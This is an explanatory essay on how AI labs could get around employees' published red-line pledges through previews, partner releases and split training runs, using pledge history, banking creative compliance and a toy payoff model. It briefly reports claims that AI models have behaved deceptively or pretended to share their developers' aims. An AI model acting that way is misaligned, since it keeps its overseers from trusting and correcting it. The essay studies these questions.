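# How AI labs could design around a published employee red line

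## What an employee red line is and what it means to design around one

A red line is an act or condition that the people who set it say must not occur. Employees can set one for their own employer and back it with a pledge, a public promise to make some sacrifice, such as stopping work or resigning, if the employer crosses the line. The pledge's trigger is the condition that obliges signers to act. The idea has supporters among people who worry about the frontier labs, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI models. These companies still depend on their researchers, many of whom say publicly that the technology could go badly wrong.

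A red line that an employee mentions only to the boss has little force. *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a researcher who joins a lab for its safety commitments, tells a manager what would be grounds for quitting, and gets a serious nod. A few months later the company drops the commitments. One resignation will probably not bring them back, and a threat to quit at the next breach sounds weaker than the first. The post suggests that many employees sign the same agreement to resign and show it to their employer.

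The employer can then read the wording as closely as the signers did. A company that wants to go ahead can design around the red line by finding conduct that falls outside the trigger's wording but still brings about what the signers wrote the trigger to prevent. The LessWrong author expected this, writing that the best move for an employer who cared nothing for safety would be to "specification-game the red-lines". Specification gaming is a term from AI research for satisfying the letter of an instruction while missing its point.

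### What tech workers have pledged so far

Technology workers have made promises of this sort for about a decade. Signers of the 2016 "Never Again" pledge, which The Living Library reprints, promised to try to correct misuse of data from inside their organisations, to speak out if that failed, and to resign rather than comply if forced to take part. The pledge covered misuse that the signers themselves considered "illegal or unethical", so an employer could hardly avoid it through careful wording, but outsiders could not tell when an employer had triggered it. The signers did not promise to resign together, and the organisers called the pledge "a personal, individual commitment" in neveragain.tech's *Where to go from here*.

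Google staff came closer to a joint pledge in 2018, over Dragonfly, a search engine the company was developing for China. An engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, asked colleagues to pay into a strike fund. The red line was launching Dragonfly in China without a proper privacy review, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Some Google staff members collect money for strike fund*. Nineteen current employees, out of tens of thousands, and two former ones soon pledged $115,000, according to the tally on Fong-Jones's own site in *Google employees raise more than 200000 in pledges for strike fund* (2018).

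A much larger threat came at OpenAI in November 2023, over who ran the company rather than what it built. The board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, as The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The letter, which Neowin printed in *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, demanded that every director resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, and that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, return. Altman was back within days. The board had little room to design around these demands, since a director either resigns or stays. Signing was also less risky than it looked, because Microsoft had promised all the signers jobs.

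More recent pressure has been about military work. In February 2026, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic, which was refusing to drop its limits on military use of its models. Axios, in *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), saw the letter as a test of whether staff could get their own employers to adopt similar red lines. In May, Google DeepMind staff in Britain sought union recognition as part of a campaign against military contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that their demands included an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. One worker told The National (2026) that members would discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop work on improving Gemini, Google's main AI model. This is the closest thing to a current threat to stop work at a frontier lab, but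 no specific event has been set as the trigger.

As of early December 2026, there is no known public pledge by a frontier lab's employees to stop work if their employer takes a specified step in building or releasing a dangerous model. People have proposed such pledges. lovkush's *When would you leave Anthropic*, published in August 2026, recounts a house party conversation in which the blogger suggested to an Anthropic researcher that lab staff publish their personal red lines. By the blogger's admittedly shaky recollection, the researcher expected staff to treat this as a formality and paste in a standard statement that had no consequences.

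### The May proposal and the July letter

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) is the most detailed proposal for a stoppage. Each signer would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months once at least N employees at every frontier lab have signed. The proposal leaves N and K open until lab staff have been surveyed. Walking away could mean taking a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or turning up but doing only safety work. The provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers would give their real names and prove where they work, but a website would show only running totals for unnamed organisations, and the names would become public only once every lab had N signers.

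The trigger in this scheme is the number of employees who sign, not whether a lab behaves recklessly or well. Because the pledge needs N signers at each lab, a single lab that stays below N keeps everyone at work, and its management could block the stoppage just by discouraging its own employees from signing. Turnover would also lower the count, since the author thinks that signers should withdraw when they leave the lab they signed for. Careful definitions of "deploy" or "model" would not fix this weakness, because it lies in recruiting signers.

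"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published two months later, on 28 July 2026, has far more signers and makes no threat. In it, frontier lab employees ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems themselves carry out. They argue that society may need to buy time and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. A launch-day copy of the list by akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported 1,224 signers the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and Simon Willison gave 1,324 a few days later. According to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, which uses staff totals from LinkedIn, the signers include 9.8% of Anthropic's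 employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

Nobody who signed the letter promised to stop work, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signers did not ask any company to slow down now. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Staff and management were petitioning the US government together, so it would be odd to read the letter as a line drawn against employers. The government has not sounded keen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" in September, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

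The letter's wording does bear on pledges. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, went through the letter clause by clause and objected to phrases such as "address emerging risks". He suspected that the public would take this to mean models that sometimes break into other companies' computers, while signers would have human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but thought this was the right choice because it let more people sign. That seems a fair trade in a request to government. The same ambiguity would do real damage in a pledge's trigger, because signers who had read a phrase differently would disagree about what it meant just as the company came near the line.

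### An invented pledge in five parts

With no real pledge to examine, an invented one has to serve. Nobody has signed the following:

> We will stop capability work if, before 1 January 2029, the company deploys a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP without a published independent safety assessment.

Capability work makes models more powerful rather than safer. Deploying a model means making it available for use, though definitions differ on whether this includes use by its own developer. FLOP are arithmetic operations, and the number a developer uses to train a model (its training compute) is a common rough measure of the model's scale. 10^27 FLOP is a thousand trillion trillion operations. Suppose the signers' purpose is to keep any model of this size out of use until someone outside the company has examined it and the public can read the result.

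| Part | Words | How the company could keep to the words and defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "the company" | It licenses the model to a partner, and the partner puts it on the market. |
| Act | "deploys" | It opens the model to a million people and calls this a research preview, or sets it to work only among its own staff. |
| Object | "a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP" | It trains in two stages of 6 × 10^26 FLOP each and counts each stage as a separate model. |
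| Missing safeguard | "without a published independent safety assessment" | It pays an outside firm for a two-page review of minor risks and publishes that. |
| Date | "before 1 January 2029" | It finishes the model in 2028 and launches it, unassessed, on New Year's Day. |

The signers have to stop work only if all five conditions hold at once, so the company can avoid a strike by making sure one of them fails. But each condition has a purpose. The compute threshold keeps small, harmless models from triggering a strike, the date lets people sign who would never commit permanently, and the assessment gives the company a way to comply. Removing any of these would make the pledge harder for the company to avoid, but it would also make people less willing to sign. The LessWrong post describes a similar tension in how serious an incident the red line should require. Nobody gives up millions of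 dollars in unvested shares over a minor incident, but one serious enough to justify that sacrifice may come too late for resigning to help.

Fong-Jones seems to have noticed the gap in the fourth part in 2018. A trigger of "launch without a privacy review" gives management a reason to pressure reviewers into signing off. The Register (2018) reported that the strike call also covered this kind of pressure. Naming a workaround in the red line can close it, but only if someone has thought of it.

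A company might make some of the moves in the table for ordinary reasons. It might start with a limited preview because it is short of computing power, or sell through a partner because the partner has the customers. Whatever the reason, the model is in use, no outsider has assessed it, and the pledge does not require its signers to act. A move with this effect is a design-around whether or not the company intended it, and showing intent usually takes separate evidence.

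### Open crossings, concealment and honest disagreement

A red line can fail through an open crossing as well as a design-around. In an open crossing, the company does what the trigger names without disguising it. For example, the company might release a model of 3 × 10^27 FLOP to the public in 2028 with no assessment. The only remaining question would then be whether the signers kept their word.

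Concealment means doing what the trigger names and hiding it, for example by reporting 9 × 10^26 FLOP for a run that used twice as many. Tighter wording would not prevent that, though access to the records might. A design-around can survive full disclosure, because the company can publish everything it did and still point out that the trigger's wording does not cover it. The dispute over Google's Dragonfly project was partly about concealment. The Register wrote of growing evidence that Google had run the project outside its normal procedures to avoid resistance from staff, and people on the project described pressure to have it ready for early 2019. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said instead that the work was at a very early stage, and that Google did not know whether it would or could launch in China but thought the question worth exploring.

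People can also disagree in good faith about what a red line's words mean. In 2018, Google's Jeff Dean, DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and DeepMind itself joined others in pledging to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In April 2026, Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026) argues that staying to build the AI after that agreement amounts to supporting such weapons, and that signers should explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit. Turner also gives the counterargument that failing to prohibit a use in a contract is not the same as actively supporting it. Under the contract, the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner considers this language non-binding.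 Management defended providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms as a responsible way to support national security.

Nothing in Turner's account suggests that Google shaped the deal to fit around the pledge. The Pentagon was pressing all its AI contractors for much the same terms. The two sides disagree about whether "support" covers working for the supplier, which the pledge's drafters left open. Turner's complaint that Dean had stayed is out of date, since Dean left Google in August 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026).

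## Three views on whether a published line can hold

Employee pledges are too rare for anyone to have studied how companies respond to them. The arguments about whether a published line can hold come from people who write about states, banks, AI laws and AI companies' own policies, so applying them to a staff pledge takes some care. There are roughly three views. Some people think precise wording mostly helps the company, because it shows what the company can do without provoking a response. Others think it still restrains the company, because working around the line takes effort and people notice. A third group thinks design-arounds are a side issue, because a company that wants to do the forbidden thing can simply do it, argue about what the line meant, or get the line changed, and may have decent reasons for doing so.

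### Precise wording shows where it is safe to step

The best evidence for pessimism about precise wording comes from banking. In *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (2010), Doreen McBarnet drew on about 25 years of research into how businesses respond to rules, including interviews with bankers, lawyers, accountants and regulators. She found that businesses routinely designed around rules, which she called "creative compliance". One interviewee said that if the law is inconvenient for a deal, "the lawyer must get round it".

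One of McBarnet's examples is the first Basel accord, a 1988 international agreement that required banks to hold capital as a cushion against losses. It gave most credit to "tier 1" capital such as ordinary shares, because a bank in trouble does not have to repay its shareholders. Within a year, banks had preference shares that they could claim as tier 1 because the shares were permanent on paper, although in practice the bank could redeem them after five years. Banks also developed "hybrid" capital, which counted as equity for the banking regulator and as debt for the tax authority. The banks' lawyers could work out from the accord's definitions exactly which features these instruments needed.

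Clear rules and thresholds are, in McBarnet's words, "particularly valuable material for legal engineers". Lawyers use them as a specification when designing a deal, and the bank then has "bright line rules to point to" if anyone complains. A pledge with a threshold of 10^27 FLOP could work the same way. A company could train a model with 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP, 1% below the threshold. A signer who still wanted to strike would have to persuade colleagues that the pledge's purpose mattered more than the number they had all agreed on, and many of them would be relieved to have a reason to stay at work.

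Vaguer wording is the obvious alternative, and McBarnet favours broad principles that can override specific rules. But lawyers can argue over the wording of a principle too, and someone has to be willing to enforce it. In the 1990s, McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied the British panel that policed company accounts. The law required accounts to give a "true and fair view", and the chairman of the accounting standards board wanted this principle used against accounts that followed every rule but still misled. McBarnet and Whelan found no case in which the panel used it that way. It did, however, quite often reject companies' attempts to use the principle to justify departing from a specific rule. If a standing official body was this reluctant to act on a principle, employees would probably be more so, since each would be risking a job on a judgement call.

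Dan Altman, a political scientist, has studied the same contest between states. His 2015 thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, describes crises in which one side draws red lines and the other looks for ways "to advance without attacking". It covers the Berlin blockade, the Cuban missile crisis and every seizure of part of another state's territory since 1918. Two-thirds of these land grabs targeted a grey area, either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. Land grabs in such places more often gained territory without starting a war.

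Altman's evidence does not quite support the complaint about precision. A grey area arises where a line is unclear or incomplete, and more precise wording would fix some of these cases. It would not fix a line that clearly covers one route but omits another. For example, a ban on reactors and reprocessing plants, which yield plutonium, still lets a state build a bomb by enriching uranium. The invented pledge has the same fault, because it clearly restricts "the company" but does not cover partners.

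Neither body of work gives a failure rate. McBarnet interviewed people whose job was to get around rules, and Altman's two-thirds is a share of only the land grabs that took place. Red lines may have deterred states from seizing many other islands, which the count would not include.

### Detours cost something, and people can see them

Campaigners for AI red lines want precise wording because nobody can enforce a line unless they can tell when someone has crossed it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that outsiders could check and someone would enforce. As of early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any.

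Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight colleagues describe a good red line in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). The forbidden behaviour should be "well-defined and measurable", obviously unacceptable, and the same everywhere. They also want compliance to require more than a simple filter on the model's outputs. Developers might have to make a documented case in advance that a system is safe, then monitor it in use and shut it down if it breaks the rule. Russell and colleagues admit that some of their own proposed lines fall short. For example, they would ban AI systems from advising on weapons of mass destruction, but what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows.

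They were writing about the behaviour of AI systems, with regulators as the likely enforcers, but their requirement that a violation be obviously unacceptable also works well for a staff pledge. If nearly everyone on staff thinks that releasing an untested model of a certain size would be outrageous, they will probably still think so after the company releases it through a partner, because they object to the release itself and not to a breach of the pledge's wording. The wording gives them a date and a fact to rally around.

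Holden Karnofsky made a related case for company policies in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has some dangerous capability, and to delay releasing or developing the model until they are. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. He suggests applying the commitment if, with the model's help, a college-educated person with no relevant expertise would have something like a 10% chance of success, given perhaps $50,000 and six months.

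This kind of line describes the danger itself, while a compute threshold is only a proxy for it. Splitting a training run in two would not let the company avoid the line if the finished model could still coach the novice. But it is much harder to measure whether a model has crossed this kind of line. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would involve people making and releasing weapons, so developers use easier tests, and a model can look harmless because the testers did not know how to draw out its full abilities. Karnofsky suggests using skilled testers and leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards are due once tests suggest that the capability is near.

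Some companies' policies bring the board or the wider staff into key decisions. Karnofsky also favored this, because he thought it would increase "the number of eyes on these decisions" and make it likelier that somebody would notice a breach. Outside audits would help too. Employees are better placed than a regulator to notice one, because a company that wants to divide a training run, or prepare a model for a partner to sell, needs its own engineers to do the work, and some of them may have signed the pledge.

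McBarnet's interviews support the point about cost. One interviewee said that a product's potential depended on "the ratio of cost it would incur to get round" the legal, tax and accounting difficulties. Solving one difficulty usually created others, which required more companies, partners or jurisdictions. Regulators also sometimes caught up. In 1989 the Bank of England let the Royal Bank of Scotland count an unusual kind of floating-rate note towards its capital, then refused further issues when the Basel committee objected that such instruments could undermine the accord. The first issue still went through, which may be tolerable with bank capital, but a single release of a dangerous AI model could be enough to cause serious harm.

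The people who draw a line can also learn from each failure. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) pairs red lines with monitoring of AI incidents, on the grounds that incidents supply the evidence needed to "identify, refine, and enforce" the lines. A government can amend a rule for everyone at once, but the organisers of a pledge would have to ask hundreds of signatories to agree to a stricter version, possibly during a dispute with their employer.

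Karnofsky never thought visibility would be enough by itself. "One should not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing" towards large commercial opportunities, he warns in the 2024 piece, and he looks to regulation and probably international coordination in the long run. A staff pledge falls somewhere between a voluntary commitment and a regulation. The company did not write it and cannot withdraw it, but only staff can enforce it, and they would lose their pay by doing so.

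### The company may have no need of a detour

A fait accompli is a limited gain that one side takes without permission, hoping the other will let it go. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) explains it with the example of someone who wants a stranger's wallet. He can shoot the stranger and take it, demand it at gunpoint, or attempt a fait accompli by grabbing it and betting that the stranger won't fight to get it back. By Altman's count, states have seized islands 36 times since 1918, and only the seizure of the Falklands led to war. A lab could make the same bet by releasing the forbidden model and expecting most of the signers to keep working there.

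Altman therefore belongs partly in this camp. He warns in his 2018 slides that "a clear declaratory policy is no panacea". In *When Redlines Fail*, Altman and Powers (2022) start their list of problems with the possibility that an adversary "can simply ignore" a red line, although they do not want governments to stop drawing them. Altman's preferred remedy is a tripwire, meaning troops stationed where an attacker cannot advance without running into them, as in West Berlin. Tripwires make a response more likely, however the threat is worded. The closest equivalent at a lab might be to have signers among the few people whose work is essential to a launch.

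A company may cross a line without anyone being able to say when. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what conditions for a pause people would have written in 2020. One might have been an AI that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. The paper concludes that AI models "have now done or nearly-done all of those things", and that companies should pause now. Development continued throughout. Much the same happened with the idea that AI systems should not act unsupervised on the open internet. Companies now sell agents to do this, and people now argue about permission settings and monitoring instead.

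Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 shows how hard it can be for a lab to tell whether a model has crossed a line. One of the company's thresholds concerned models that could do AI research. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of the automated tests to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of sixteen staff, who judged whether three months of improvements could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic followed up with the last five because several of their answers seemed inconsistent. It reported that all five had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or grown more pessimistic on reflection, and its final count was zero out of sixteen. Critics objected that the company had not questioned the other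 eleven in the same way. Anthropic expected such judgements to become "substantially more ambiguous".

This is good evidence about red lines based on what a model can do, because capabilities improve gradually and people dispute the tests. It is weaker evidence about pledges triggered by a company's action, such as a release, which usually has a date even if the first preview and the full launch are months apart.

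Companies can also change the rule. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out which capabilities require which safeguards, and dropped its commitment to pause development. Anthropic argued in the policy that if a responsible developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

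Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and argued for the change, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily have got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a matter of trust and asks how far the company broke its promises.

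Some of that dispute was about what earlier promises had meant. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that all of his past work on if-then commitments had relied on government policy to make them effective, and had generally discussed escape clauses. The 2024 piece does suggest one that would release a company from its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building a more capable model. A commenter replied that the same piece defines the commitments with the words "if needed, we will delay", and that it would be strange to read an unstated exception for rivals into those words. So less than two years after the piece came out, its writer and an attentive reader disagreed about what a short, plain sentence in it meant.

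Anthropic had another reason for the revision that bears on design-arounds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that the old policy created a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because declaring it could mean very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The public could then have ended up with a misleading picture of the risk. This is close to McBarnet's point, and it comes from a company that had operated under such a line. A threatened walkout would create the same incentive, so staff should look most closely at how the company reaches the findings that could hurt it most.

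An employee pledge is harder to amend than a company policy because it belongs to the signers. But if its trigger refers to the company's own framework, such as "if the company breaks its safety policy", management can move the line by editing the policy. Management can also try to change the signers' minds. Its best argument would be that other labs will carry on if employees at one lab stop work, which is the same problem a lab faces when it pauses alone. Some signers might decide in good faith that the pledge no longer makes sense.

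### The choice in numbers

A small model helps show what these people disagree about. Suppose the lab gains V from the forbidden act and loses W if staff walk out. If it crosses the line openly, staff walk out with probability p. If it takes a detour, it loses D in arranging it, and staff walk out with probability q. The lab picks the option with the highest expected value. The figures below are made up, with V = 100, W = 300 and D = 20 throughout.

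| The lab's choice | Expected value | p = 0.5, q = 0.2 | p = 0.05, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross openly | V − pW | −50 | 85 |
| Take the detour | V − D − qW | 20 | 80 |

With p at 0.5, an open crossing has an even chance of setting off a walkout that would lose the lab three times what the act is worth, so the lab will not cross openly. If it takes the detour, it gives up 20 for certain and has a one-in-five chance of losing 300, an expected loss of 60. The lab still comes out 20 ahead on average, so it takes the detour. The pledge has prevented the open crossing, but the model is still used.

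The signers could deter the detour by being a little more willing to act. The detour is no longer worthwhile for the lab once q exceeds (V − D)/W = 80/300, or about 0.27. To deter the open crossing, the signers need p above V/W, or about 0.33. The threshold for the detour is lower because arranging it reduces the lab's gain by 20, but it may be harder to reach because the lab will insist that it kept to the line.

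In the last column, staff rarely walk out, even over an open crossing. The expected loss from crossing openly is only 15, so the lab has no reason to spend 20 on avoiding it. A lab prefers the detour to an open crossing only when D is less than (p − q)W, meaning the detour costs less than the expected walkout loss it prevents. So if a company spends money to stay just outside a pledge's wording, the signers can take it as a sign that management believes the threat.

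On McBarnet's argument, p is high and q is low because a precise threshold gives signers a clear signal when the company crosses it and a clear excuse when the company stops just short. Russell and Karnofsky are more hopeful about D and q, and the example shows that a modest increase in either would be enough. The detour would not be worth taking if it cost more than 40 with q still at 0.2, or if it cost 30 and q rose to 0.24. The people who expect companies to ignore or renegotiate their lines doubt that p is high enough.

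Vague wording is a gamble under the same numbers. Suppose the signers replace the threshold with a promise to stop work if the lab releases "a dangerously untested model". The lab can no longer point to a number, so q goes up. But some signers will now hesitate even over a blatant case, so p goes down. If both are 0.3, the detour is worth −10 and the open crossing is worth 10, so the lab crosses openly. If both are 0.35, the detour is worth −25 and the open crossing −5, so the lab refrains. The outcome depends on how much the vaguer wording weakens the signers' conviction, and there is no good way to know this before the lab tests it.

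Anthropic's argument about competitors affects the first row of the table. Refraining is worth 0 only if the lab loses nothing by it. If a rival would release a similar model and take customers worth 50, refraining is worth −50. An open crossing with p at 0.5 is then worth the same as refraining, and q would have to exceed 130/300, or about 0.43, to deter the detour. A pledge at a single lab therefore has to be much more credible in a close race than it would be without competitors. This is one argument for signing up staff at several labs at once, as the May 2026 proposal would do.

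### What the numbers leave out

The model and its table cover one decision, but a lab and its staff deal with each other for years. If signers let a detour pass, management will expect them to let the next one pass, and the signers may come to expect it too. A walkout over a detour would show management that it cannot rely on the pledge's exact wording to avoid a dispute, which might matter more to the signers than stopping that release. They could also tighten the pledge afterwards. Both sides therefore have reasons to treat the first dispute as more important than the single release at stake.

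Reputation is also missing. Customers, regulators and possible recruits may think less of a company that games its employees' pledge, even if nobody stops work. In 2026 people accused Anthropic of breaking promises, though there was no strike. This harm could be counted as part of D, but its size depends on how many people outside the company hear about the detour and agree that it was one. Openly crossing the line would also damage the company's reputation, perhaps more.

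The largest simplification is probably treating the lab as one person with one value of V. The people who want the release may work in a different part of the lab from those who would have to explain a walkout to investors. Some executives share the signers' worries and might quietly welcome a pledge that gave them a reason to say no to a launch, so their V could be close to zero. If the engineers who would have to build the detour are reluctant, the work could also be harder in ways that no budget would show.

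D can also be zero or negative when a company has ordinary commercial reasons for a limited preview or a partner deal. In the model, such a company behaves the same way as a scheming one.

Finally, the model assumes that the lab knows p and q. A list of signatures gives management a rough idea of p, though some people sign and stay. Management has much less evidence about q, because nobody has signed anything about the detour.

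## Whether "deployment" covers previews and limited releases

Signers of the invented pledge must stop work if the company "deploys" a large model that no outsider has publicly assessed. A company usually takes weeks or months to move from a finished model to full public access, and during that time it can say that it has not deployed the model yet.

### From a finished model to general release

Outside testers are often the first people other than the developer's staff to try a new model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. It had already given the model to outside groups, including government organisations, which tested it for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

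The developer may next let selected partners use the model for their own work. It may then open the model to everyone, labeling it "experimental" or "preview" to warn users to expect faults and changes. Paying customers often use the model through an API, which lets their software send requests to it. At general release, the developer offers the model as a standard product.

Companies skip release steps and change their order. Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free while still calling it experimental. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (short chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens while the public had no access to it. So a pledge cannot rely on the first payment or the word "preview" to determine when a model is in real use.

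### Three definitions of "deploy"

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, defines deployment broadly. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model.

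The European Union's AI Act uses the phrase "placing on the market" instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company does this when it first makes a general-purpose model available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's examples include offering a model through an API, a cloud service or a website chatbot, or as a copy on a customer's own machines. The Commission says its guidelines for model providers are not legally binding but will guide enforcement.

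A third definition comes from 63 British parliamentarians, who told Google DeepMind in August 2025 that "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed". PauseAI, the campaign group that organised the appeal, published it as *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025).

Suppose the company has a model above 10^27 FLOP, has published no independent assessment, and takes the steps below in order. The signers must stop work at the first "yes" in the column their pledge follows.

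| Step | California: a third party can use it | EU: commercial supply on the EU market | Parliamentarians: the public can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers examine it | No | Probably not | No |
| Selected partners use it for their own work | Yes | Yes, if a partner gets it in the EU | No |
| Anyone can try an "experimental" version free | Yes | Yes, if people in the EU can | Yes |
| Anyone can pay for access through an API | Yes | Yes, if people in the EU can | Yes |
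| General release | Yes | Yes, if it includes the EU | Yes |

Work would stop earliest under California's definition. Under the parliamentarians' definition, the company could supply a thousand businesses for years without that counting as deployment. A company that took "deploy" to mean general release would have the most freedom, because it could serve a hundred million people without deploying as long as it called the service a preview.

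Defining deployment by reference to outsiders still leaves room for dispute. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares several laws and bills, and finds that New York's RAISE Act follows California in referring to third parties. A proposed federal law would instead define deploying as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A company's lawyers could argue that an API customer never has the model outside the developer's custody, because the customer receives only answers while the model stays on the developer's servers. That would be a strained reading of a statute, but it might be enough to divide several hundred employees who would rather not strike.

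California's exception can also be stretched, because it depends on the "primary purpose" of a release. Developers learn something from every early user, so a company could describe almost any limited release as an evaluation. That would be hard to believe if the users were paying and doing their ordinary work.

### Google's "experimental" model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had committed to assessing the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and to being open about how it did so. It had also promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025) judged in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this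 promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, reports that Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that the model had no model card because the company considered it an "experimental" release. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, when it moved the model from "experimental" to "preview". PauseAI describes the two versions as essentially the same. The card did not mention outside testing until Google updated it on 28 April, and the update did not name the testers.

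A Google spokesperson also told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a fuller technical report with the final version. After the parliamentarians complained, a spokesperson said that Google was meeting its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

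If Google did test the model before 25 March, it probably kept to the letter of its promise to assess risks before deploying. PauseAI almost concedes this, since it accuses Google of breaking only the "spirit" of that commitment. It also accuses Google of explicitly breaking another commitment by not saying whether governments had taken part in the testing. Neither PauseAI nor Fortune's reporters showed that Google chose the label to delay the card. But for 22 days anyone could use arguably the most capable model in the world but not read about its safety tests, and Google's product head gave the label as the reason.

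Under a pledge that used the parliamentarians' definition, signers would have had to act on the first day, whereas a pledge that applied only to the final version would have required nothing of them during the whole period. California's law would now require a report by the day of the experimental release if the model was trained with enough compute to be covered.

A company loses almost nothing by calling a release experimental. In the earlier numerical example, if the company loses nothing by taking the detour, the chance of a walkout needed to deter it rises from about 27% to 33%, the same as for an open crossing. The signers would have to be as ready to strike over an "experimental" launch as over an openly declared deployment, which is hard when the pledge doesn't define "deploys".

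### OpenAI's "not a frontier model"

When OpenAI published no safety report on GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it argued that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks, as Nolan reported. Customers could use GPT-4.1 for real work, so it was plainly deployed, and OpenAI's argument was about which models deserve a report rather than the type of release.

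OpenAI could point to earlier statements in support. In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson cited a 2023 post in which the company said it would prioritise safety testing for models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", as well as OpenAI's safety framework. The framework focuses on new deployments that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability for which OpenAI has not already documented safeguards. A company with limited testing staff has a reasonable case for assigning them to its strongest models.

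Critics thought the exclusion was too convenient. SplxAI, a security testing firm, ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations with a financial-adviser chatbot and found that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse. That result is evidence about everyday safeguards, but it provides little evidence about the severe harms that OpenAI's framework was meant to catch. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether models like this needed testing, but he thought OpenAI should have been clearer that it had backed off an earlier commitment.

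If a pledge covered only "frontier models", a company could keep its strongest model for selected partners and then say, truthfully, that everything it sold to the public was behind the frontier. The invented pledge rules out this argument because its threshold is a number of operations, which applies whether or not a better model exists.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the case for limited release

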